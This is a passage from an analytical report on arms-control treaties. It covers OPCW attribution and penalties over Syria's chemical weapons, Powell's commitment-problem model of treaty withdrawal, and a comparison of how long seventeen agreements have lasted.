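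The United States bombed Syrian targets without waiting for these investigations, first within days of the Khan Shaykhun attack and again in April 2018 after a chlorine attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition that carried out the 2018 strikes should have asked for a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection might have clarified what that site was for, but it would have done little to deter the next attack, since Syria had already been caught and bombed once.

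### Naming the attacker

In June 2018 the convention's members voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. They took the decision in the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, where Russia has one vote and no veto. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, and things then moved slowly:

- In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine.
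- In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of this.
- In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the OPCW. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes to suspend Syria's rights* gives the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against.

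The penalty came four years after the attacks. It was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a sanction on a member, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. The penalty had no visible effect on the Syrian government, which still had not met any of the Council's conditions when it fell.

al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out what the Ltamenah finding implied. Syria's declared stock had been gone for three years, so the government had either hidden some of its sarin or started making it again.

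The team works to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs. In its fifth report, in January 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder on caves near Kafr Zeita between 19:00 and 19:40 on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. This was the seventh attack the team had investigated. The new Syrian government helped by opening the country to investigators and handing over records.

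### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme.

The most important discovery came in May 2026, when searchers at undeclared sites in northern and central Syria found 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah and 25 rockets resembling those fired at Ghouta, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that they also found raw ingredients for sarin, as well as hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces were known to use in making it. Hexamine helps with attribution because few other sarin producers are known to have used it.

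*How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud that inspectors had long suspected but lacked the material evidence to prove. The OPCW's language is more careful, but its director-general had already said in March that new information supported the conclusion that the old government had withheld the extent of its programme. The bombs and rockets show that the declaration was false, but because they were empty, they don't show how much usable sarin Syria still had when Assad fell.

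Russia's representative told the Security Council in June that those celebrating the discovery should "cool their ardour" and that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In September Russia blamed the OPCW's staff for dragging out the Syrian case for more than ten years. That accusation is hard to accept now that undeclared munitions have turned up at undeclared sites.

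Inspectors made these finds by interviewing former weapons experts, reading tens of thousands of pages of documents and searching alongside Syrian teams, not by using better sensors. They could do this only because the new government wanted them to. Even then, they lost evidence. In August 2025 former officials told them about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone when the team arrived in January 2026. Syrian officials said they had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Israeli airstrikes on Syrian weapons sites after Assad's fall may also have destroyed evidence, and the war with Iran forced OPCW staff to leave Syria in March.

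Syria amended its declaration in June to include another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and the empty munitions. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under verification in Syria since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in early November an OPCW team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said in an interview that he doubts the declaration will ever be completely accurate (quoted in Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

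The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported. As late as 24 May, Syria had completed none of the measures set as conditions for ending the suspension. The members had agreed in November 2025 that the Council could take partial progress into account, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) and its later reports. This was sensible, since the new government was cooperating, but that cooperation resulted from a civil war rather than the penalty.

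### The cases involving Russia

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who was exposed to the poison, died that July. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identification but did not say where the poison came from. Britain blamed Russian operatives, and Russia denied involvement.

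The case of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, followed a similar course. He fell ill on a flight in August 2020 and recovered in Germany, where the OPCW found a Novichok-type nerve agent in samples from his body. Russia denied poisoning him. He died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and Russian authorities attributed his death to illness. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin originally from a South American frog, in samples from his remains. The OPCW's director-general replied that using a toxin to kill violates the ban on chemical weapons whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. (The Biological Weapons Convention may cover such use too.) His reply addressed only the law, and the finding about Navalny's death still rests on national investigations.

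The accusations in Ukraine concern a much milder chemical, the tear gas CS. OPCW teams have made three visits at Kyiv's request and confirmed that several battlefield samples contained CS, though the visits did not establish who had used it. Police may use CS against rioters, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare, partly because it can drive soldiers out of cover and into gunfire.

Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of violating the convention. Russia asked for a technical visit of its own in July 2025 and was still discussing the terms with the OPCW in March 2026. FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page of commentary by analysts critical of Moscow, says that every past Russian claim that Ukraine was making chemical weapons has proved groundless.

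Ukraine published a national investigation in November 2026 that blamed Russian forces. Britain told the members that month that the OPCW's staff had confirmed the report's methods met the organisation's standards, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Approving the methods did not endorse the conclusion, and Britain itself asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible independently.

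The OPCW can't do this on its own initiative. The 2018 decision created an attribution team for Syria only, and the members would have to vote to create another for each new case. The same limit applies to Sudan, where the director-general called the allegations of chemical attacks "of serious concern" but said no member had made a sufficiently substantiated request.

### Three steps instead of two

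Comparing the cases shows where each one stopped.

| Case | What the OPCW confirmed | Who assigned blame | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | The OPCW: Syria's air force | Loss of voting rights in 2021 |
| Salisbury, 2018 | A Novichok agent | Britain and its allies: Russia | Expulsion of Russian diplomats, national sanctions |
| Navalny, 2020 | A Novichok-type agent | Western governments: Russia | National sanctions |
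| Ukraine | CS in several samples | Ukraine and its allies: Russia | National sanctions |

The toy case from earlier in the report can include attribution. Let a be the chance that investigators can convincingly name the violator once they have detected a violation, and let r now be the chance of a response after they have done so. Compliance then pays when

p × a × r ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose the threshold is again 0.25, p is 0.95, a is 0.5 and r is 0.4. The product is 0.19, so cheating is the better choice. Perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.20, while certain attribution would raise it to 0.38 and make compliance the better choice. For a gas attack, p is often already close to 1 because victims and doctors notice, so better detection would add little.

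Attribution matters most when many countries have to agree on a response. Iklé's demand for evidence that others accept as impartial applies in those cases. A single powerful state can act without such evidence, as the United States did in 2017. The OPCW's report on Ltamenah gave the members an authoritative finding, but the penalty they imposed (L in the formula) was so small that Assad could ignore it.

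### Why members stay

Violations of the convention have been proven, one of the largest powers is suspected of violating it and has gone unpunished, and a member lied about its stockpile for over a decade. Yet 193 countries belonged to the convention in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it.

One explanation is that few states want chemical weapons. Modern armies have masks and protective suits, wind can blow gas back onto the attacker, and conventional explosives are usually more useful. Only eight members ever declared a stockpile. This explains both why most members comply and why violations don't spread. When Russia deployed a banned missile, the United States gained by leaving the INF Treaty because it could then build its own, whereas Britain had no use for nerve agents and would have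 gained nothing by leaving the CWC after Salisbury.

As with the NPT, the convention's members are largely countries that had already decided against the weapons. The states that stayed out are some evidence for this. North Korea, widely believed to hold a large stockpile, has never joined, and Syria joined only when it faced airstrikes. al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) argues that the convention was built on the assumption that countries willing to sign would also comply, and so has no real means of enforcement.

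But some members still find uses for these chemicals. Assad's forces used them against people without masks, and if the accusations against Russia are right, it has used nerve agents for assassination and tear gas in trench warfare. None of these uses requires a large stockpile. Russia could therefore destroy 40,000 tonnes under inspection while giving up little that it wanted.

The other explanation, that a violator loses little by staying in, fits these cases better. Syria lost its votes but remained a member, and the OPCW could not make it open its sites. Russia has lost its seat on the Executive Council, where the OPCW (2026) listed it as an observer in March, but it still votes in the Conference and can dispute the OPCW's findings as a member. A violator would lose more by leaving, because that would look like a confession and because members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals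 to countries outside the convention.

This answer is harder to test than the first, because no member has ever faced a penalty heavy enough to make leaving attractive. The airstrikes and sanctions that hurt Syria came from individual governments and would probably have followed whether or not Syria was a member. The answer also doesn't explain why the many members that comply stay, which has more to do with not wanting the weapons.

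Light penalties had one benefit in Syria. Assad never left the convention, so it still bound the government that replaced him, and inspectors could begin visiting suspected sites three months after his fall. If he had withdrawn, the Security Council's 2013 resolution would still have applied, but the new government would have had to rejoin the convention before its ordinary inspection rules covered Syria again.

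## Shifts in power and the right to withdraw

Assad's government broke the CWC for years without leaving it. Other governments have left arms treaties openly, while their partners knew what forces those governments had. As the toy case showed, better detection can't stop open withdrawal. A shift in the balance of power can quickly change what a state expects to gain outside a treaty.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how a bargain can fail even when both sides know all the facts. War destroys things that both sides want, so some division of the disputed goods should always leave each better off than fighting, which makes it puzzling that wars happen at all. A common answer is that states misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and Powell accepts that this explains a good deal, but not everything. He also points to the *commitment problem*, in which a state that expects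 to be stronger later can't credibly promise to still accept today's terms then, because no court can hold it to its word.

Powell's main historical example is the 1930s. Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler, partly because they did not know what would satisfy him. As Britain learned more, war became more likely, because British leaders concluded that they were unwilling to concede what he wanted.

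### A numerical example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states share something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining value, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year. Both states know all of this.

1. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning 800, which is worth 560 on average.
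2. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole 100.
3. From next year, the rising state could fight for a 70 per cent chance of winning 720, which is worth 504. It would refuse any terms worth less, so the declining state can expect at most 396 of the remaining 900.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 496 to the declining state, so it fights now.

Both states would prefer a peaceful split of 600 for the declining state and 400 for the rising one, since war gives them 560 and 240 on average. But the declining state knows that the rising state would sign this deal today and break it next year, when it could get 504 by fighting.

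Powell's general condition for a breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁ is what the rising state can secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining state can secure by fighting, and B is the total value to be shared. δ is the weight the states give to the next period, and it equals 1 in the example. The left-hand side measures the shift in power, and the right-hand side measures what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 504 − 240 = 264 and the saving is 200, so bargaining fails.

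The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by ten percentage points a year and reached 70 per cent in the fifth year, the declining state could take all 400 from the first four years and as much as 264 afterwards, for a total of 664. It could expect only 560 from war.

Powell's argument covers any inefficient use of power that lets a state lock in a larger share, including coups and civil wars, and it can reasonably be extended to arms treaties. A declining state may leave a treaty while it can still build more than its rival, and a rising state may demand better terms and leave if it doesn't get them. Either way, the inefficient outcome is an arms race instead of a war.

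*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces an important objection from Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. If a rival can see those decisions clearly, it can deter them by threatening to act first, so the danger comes from investments that might be hidden. On this view monitoring is very valuable, for much the same reason as in Coe and Vaynman's model. But monitoring can't prevent shifts that happen in the open, such as the collapse of an alliance or the growth of a third country's arsenal. China's build-up made both the INF Treaty and New START less attractive to Washington.

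### Why treaties include a way out

Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares negotiating exit clauses to discussing divorce before the wedding. Many arms-control treaties use nearly the same exit clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party decides this itself and doesn't need a court to agree.

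| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until the end of 1936, then until ended by notice | Two years |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Five years | Six months |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months |
| NPT | 25 years, later made permanent | Three months |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | Six months |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Unlimited | 150 days |
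| CWC | Unlimited | 90 days |
| New START | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months |

States have several reasons to write withdrawal clauses. Koremenos (2020) points out in *The Continent of International Law* that if a treaty says nothing about leaving, international law presumes its parties have no right to withdraw. A clause therefore provides a lawful exit in case circumstances change or other members leave. The notice period protects those who stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) makes this argument about environmental treaties, where a long wait reduces the scope for sudden opportunism. Legislatures are also more willing to approve a treaty that the country can leave.

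The protection a notice period gives depends on how fast the departing state can arm. Two years' notice was a useful warning in the 1930s, because a battleship took several years to build. Three months' notice is much less useful when a state can load stored warheads onto missiles and bombers it already has.

States sometimes try to settle in advance what would justify leaving a treaty. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it declared that a build-up of American missile defences could count as an extraordinary event if it threatened Russia's nuclear forces. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, replied that such statements did not change anyone's legal obligations. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of what makes arms control endure, serious legal questions remain about what counts as an extraordinary event.

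### Does an easy exit help a treaty last?

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a fixed term can make an agreement more reliable. She was replying to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had taken it as a sign of deeper commitment that US treaties last longer than agreements a president makes without the Senate's approval. Koremenos objected that many agreements end when their makers planned for them to end, and that the parties often replace them.

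Her main example is coffee. In 1962 exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. A permanent division would have been almost impossible to negotiate. Because the agreement had a limited term, each side could accept its share for a few years and bargain again later. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. Cooperation survived this shift in bargaining power because members could renegotiate the terms.

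Koremenos also tested the idea on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. Agreements made under high uncertainty about future conditions were more likely to have fixed terms. This shows that states choose fixed terms where her theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence that the terms make cooperation last. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003) presents the reasoning as a formal model in which states renegotiate as they learn how an agreement divides the gains.

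Nuclear arms control partly fits the coffee pattern of fixed terms and renegotiation. The SALT I Interim Agreement, START I and New START all had fixed terms, and each was part of an effort that lasted longer than any one treaty. But renegotiation works only if the parties still want a deal, and nothing replaced New START.

The opposing argument is that a promise is worth less if a state can easily take it back. A partner that expects an early exit will keep its own weapons programmes ready, and a dissatisfied party can use the threat of leaving to demand concessions. An exit clause can also help a violator. Ford recalls in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea used the NPT's clause in 1993 and 2003, each time after others had exposed its secret nuclear work.

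*The Irreversibility Paradox* examines six agreements and concludes that the more flexible ones lasted longer, but its evidence is thin. Almost every arms treaty has a withdrawal clause, so the clause can't explain why some lasted and others did not. By the study's own account, only one of the six was still in force and working relatively well. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, gives a better explanation in an interview included in the study. He says that limits on making plutonium for weapons have held because neither side needs more of it.

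### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to the United States or Britain. In return, the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack one another across the ocean. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

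Rivals could count these ships without inspectors, but checking their tonnage was harder, and some Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that both Germany and Japan cheated on their naval commitments. But the treaties did not end with Britain or the United States discovering the cheating and withdrawing.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty when its fixed term ran out two years later. Its government openly demanded parity, and its delegates walked out of a new naval conference in London in January 1936 when the other powers refused.

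The United States had far more industry than Japan, so the limits restrained the country best able to win a building race. Japan's withdrawal was therefore not a simple case of a rising state outgrowing its old terms. But the Americans had built well below their limits for years, while Japan had built close to its own, and in 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to the treaty limits. Japanese officers could therefore expect their relative position to worsen even if Japan kept the treaty. Leaving was still a poor way to prevent this, because it freed the United States to build much more.

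Politics inside Japan helps to explain the choice. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer conflict to a deal that would benefit the whole country, if winning would help the faction stay in power. By 1934 officers who opposed the limits dominated the Japanese navy, and the army's conquest of Manchuria had already damaged relations with the Western powers. Powell's argument about shifts in power fits Japan more closely in 1941, when naval planners expected the American building programme to leave their fleet far behind within about three years. This was one reason Japan attacked when it did.

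### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty. In its statement, it said that other states and groups were acquiring weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that it had to "develop, test, and deploy" defences against them. It did not accuse Russia of cheating. The treaty banned a nationwide defence, and the United States was leaving so that it could pursue one openly.

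The ABM Treaty could be amended, and the Clinton administration had tried to change it to allow a limited national missile defence, but Moscow refused. Russian officials said in 1999 that the ABM and START treaties were parts of a single whole.

The missile threat from countries such as North Korea gave the United States a reason to leave the ABM Treaty, and Russia's weakness made leaving less risky. The Soviet Union of 1972 could have answered an American shield with a large build-up, but by 2001 Russia had been through a decade of economic and military decline. Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on further cuts that had never taken effect. But it had signed the 2002 treaty on warhead cuts a few weeks before the American withdrawal took effect. The United States had become much stronger relative to Russia and no longer saw enough value in a bargain it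 had made when the two were closer to equal.

Better monitoring of Russia would have made no difference, because the American case for withdrawal did not depend on Russian behaviour. Monitoring of third countries might have mattered a little, since some critics thought the administration exaggerated the danger from their missiles. But Republican support for a national missile defence had been growing for years. By the end of 2004 the United States had put its first five interceptors into silos in Alaska.

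### Russia and the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty, signed in November 1990, limited the heavy conventional weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Members exchanged detailed data every year, carried out thousands of inspections, and destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

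The balance that the treaty was meant to fix in place disappeared almost immediately. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year. Several former Pact members later joined NATO, so limits based on two equal alliances made little sense. In 1999 the treaty's members signed an adapted version that set limits for each country instead, the kind of renegotiation Koremenos recommends.

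The adapted treaty never took effect. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when it signed. Russia ratified the treaty and argued that ratification and the withdrawals were separate issues. It also objected to limits on where it could station forces on its own territory, to NATO's enlargement and to planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania.

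Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections, although the treaty had no article allowing suspension. In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia the treaty's data. Russia used the withdrawal clause in 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and its exit took effect on 7 November. The NATO members of the treaty announced that they would suspend it.

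Changes in Russia's power explain much of this history. In the 1990s Russia was weak and had little choice but to accept limits that no longer matched the alliances in Europe. By 2007 its economy and armed forces were recovering, and it could refuse those limits. Inspection had worked well for 15 years, but it could not settle disputes over where Russian troops should be or which countries should join NATO.

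### Distrust and opposed goals

Supporters of stricter enforcement can argue that broken promises drove many of these exits, and the CFE Treaty is their best evidence. Russia had exceeded some of its regional limits during the war in Chechnya, and the adapted treaty stalled because of its troops in Moldova and Georgia. Compliance mattered a great deal in this case, but detection did not, because everyone knew where the troops were. Distrust of the other side explains less in the other two cases. Japan was itself a violator when it gave notice, and Washington did not cite Russian violations as its reason for leaving in 2001.

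In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defense for policy, blames Russian violations for the American exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties, but sees cheating as a symptom of a deeper conflict. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the international order while Russia and China want to replace it, so no treaty can serve all three. He argues that greater transparency wouldn't help either, since it might only make these differences clearer. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. For example, the United States could easily agree on limits with Britain but has no need to.

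The argument fits the present deadlock fairly well, and it is consistent with Powell's point that more information can reveal a conflict instead of solving one. It fits the Cold War badly, because the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed goals in 1972 and 1979 yet mostly observed limits on their missile launchers for more than a decade. Trachtenberg answers that the Soviet Union used the ABM Treaty for its own advantage, and points to the growth of its offensive forces afterwards. But a treaty requires only that each side prefer the limits to the alternative, and rivals who both fear an expensive arms race or a nuclear war may prefer them even while disagreeing about almost everything else.

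Weisiger argues that leaders weigh the costs of having no agreement against the concessions they would have to make, and he thinks today's leaders see those costs as low. Their predecessors were not convinced that nuclear war was a real danger until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Each side also fears that looking eager for arms control will invite demands on other issues, such as Ukraine. A new crisis could change these calculations, although Weisiger warns that it might instead convince Russia that nuclear threats work.

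## Whether closely inspected treaties lasted longer

If leaders mainly weigh how much worse off they would be without an agreement, as Weisiger argues, a treaty could last for decades with hardly any inspection, and several have. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on an enormous scale, yet it has been in force since March 1975. No treaty limiting only the forces of Washington and Moscow has lasted as long.

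### Treaties with little or no inspection

The BWC bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon after signing and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had little idea of the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

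No member left the convention in response. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had little to gain by leaving. Members later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

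Perfect detection might have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it could hardly have made the Biological Weapons Convention last longer, since the convention has never come close to ending. Early proof of the Soviet violation might even have put the convention at risk, because the Reagan administration would then have had to decide whether to stay bound by it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 survived without inspectors partly because it left out the tests that would have required them. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which scatter debris or send out signals that other countries can detect from far away. A small underground test can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They left underground tests out of the treaty and carried out hundreds more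 of them. The treaty did end atmospheric testing by its three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon. Members may visit one another's bases on the Moon, though none exist yet, but they have no right to inspect satellites. The lack of satellite inspections mattered little for decades, since a missile on the ground is cheaper and easier to control than a bomb in orbit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. If the American claim is right, this is the treaty's first serious test.

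The landmine ban took effect in March 1999. Its members report each year on their stocks and their progress in destroying them. They can ask for a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but they have never sent one, even though Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid banned mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and all five had left by February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the ban and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. About 160 states remain. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension and a country at war cannot withdraw until the war ends. None of the five that left accused another member of cheating, so better detection would not have kept them in.

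### Seventeen agreements compared

The table sets these four treaties beside the ones that had more inspection. It includes the 2015 Iran deal, which was not a treaty, and the American–Russian treaty of 2002 on warhead cuts. It follows these rules:

- *Monitoring* is the closest form that the agreement provided for.
- *Violation found* is "yes" if the breach was open or admitted, or if an inspecting body or several governments confirmed it.
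- *Years in force* are completed years from entry into force to the legal end, or to December 2026. A second figure shows when a main party left.
- The last column supposes that every party learned of every breach at once, while their aims and weapons stayed the same.
- A question mark shows a cell that a reasonable reader could fill in differently.

| Agreement | Monitoring | Violation found? | What ended it, or who left | Years in force | Would perfect detection have saved it? |
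|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | National technical means | Minor: debris from underground tests crossed borders (?) | In force | 63 | Not in danger |
| Outer Space Treaty | National technical means | None proven (?) | In force | 59 | Not in danger so far (?) |
| BWC | None | Yes: Soviet programme | In force | 51 | Not in danger |
| Landmine ban | Members' own reports | Yes: Yemen | In force; five left over the Russian threat | 27 | No, for the exits |
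| Washington Naval Treaty | Spies, newspapers, attachés | Not proven at the time (?) | Japan gave notice | 13 | No: Japan openly wanted parity |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | National technical means | None settled (?) | Term ended | 5 | No |
| ABM Treaty | National technical means | Yes: Krasnoyarsk radar | US left to build defences | 29 | No |
| SALT II | National technical means | Disputed: SS-25, telemetry | Senate never voted | 0 | Probably not (?) |
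| 2002 warhead treaty | None of its own | None | New START replaced it | 7 | No |
| Open Skies | Observation flights | Yes: restricted flights | In force; US and Russia left | 24 (18 to US exit) | No: the restrictions were open |
| CFE Treaty | On-site inspection | Yes: Russian forces, refused inspections | Russia left; NATO members suspended it | 34 (?) (30 to Russian exit) | No: the breaches were known |
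| INF Treaty | On-site until 2001 | Yes: 9M729 | US left | 31 | Possibly (?) |
| START I | On-site inspection | Disputes over details (?) | Term ended | 15 | No |
| New START | On-site until 2020 | Yes: refused inspections | Term ended | 15 | No |
| Iran deal | IAEA, beyond ordinary safeguards | Not before the US exit | US left, then Iran stopped complying | 9 (?) (2 to US exit) | No |
| NPT | IAEA safeguards | Yes: Iraq, North Korea, Iran | In force; North Korea left | 56 | No, for North Korea's exit (?) |
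| CWC | OPCW inspection | Yes: Syria | In force | 29 | Not in danger |

Better inspection might have made the INF Treaty last longer, since early proof of a violation might have led Russia to drop the 9M729 missile, but it might also have led Russia to leave sooner. The effect of better inspection in North Korea is also uncertain, though earlier knowledge of its plutonium might have produced a better deal before 1993.

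Four of the seventeen treaties have lasted more than fifty years, and only one of them, the NPT, has inspectors. The number of parties explains much of this apparent evidence against inspection. A treaty between two countries ends as soon as one of them leaves. The six treaties open to every country are all still in force, with or without inspectors, so their ages mostly depend on when governments wrote them.

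Expiry dates explain most of the remaining differences in how long treaties lasted. SALT I's Interim Agreement, START I and New START all ended on schedule. The 2002 treaty had less than two years left when New START replaced it. Only two of the table's treaties between Washington and Moscow took effect with no end date. The ABM Treaty lasted 29 years without inspectors, and the INF Treaty lasted 31 years with inspectors for the first thirteen. Two cases can't prove much, but they give no sign that inspection added many years.

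### Governments choose how closely to inspect

Adding more treaties to the table would not settle the question, because governments don't choose levels of inspection at random. Vaynman (2026), who co-wrote the model of open and closed deals, argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that upheaval inside a rival country, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control by making other governments less sure what the rival wants. Those that had relied on an informal understanding with it hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring. Those that had expected it to cheat may now risk signing, but only with intensive monitoring.

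The INF talks show how distrust shapes inspection. President Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel room on 10 September 1987 to settle the last issues. Verification was first on their list, and they argued over whether the Soviet Union's new leaders meant to cooperate.

Close inspection tends to go to the rivals who are most likely to cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uninspected treaty between fairly friendly states has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that inspectors cut the yearly chance for a treaty between bitter rivals from 6 per cent to 3 per cent. Over 30 years, inspection would raise the share of the rivals' treaties that survive from about 16 per cent to 40 per cent. But about 74 per cent of the friendly states' treaties would survive without inspectors, so comparing inspected treaties with uninspected ones would wrongly suggest that inspection shortens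 them.

The bias can also run the other way. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in 1987, when its relations with the West were improving. Better relations would have helped any treaty signed then last, so a simple comparison of treaties can overstate the effect of inspection. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Easy treaties

Another distortion comes from which terms states agree to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, responded to what they call the managerial school, scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars recommended aid, better ways of settling disputes and more openness instead of punishment. Two of them, Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that a high chance of discovery would deter a deliberate violation whether or not sanctions were likely, because the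 cheater could expect to gain less. This is close to claiming that states will keep treaties without enforcement if cheating is always detected.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is usually good but doubt that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They imagine a school-board member who finds that orchestras in two districts make few mistakes at concerts, though one district has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to be broken all the time.

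The authors therefore want to compare treaties by *depth*, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. This limit applies even though the countries notice and respond to every breach, however small.

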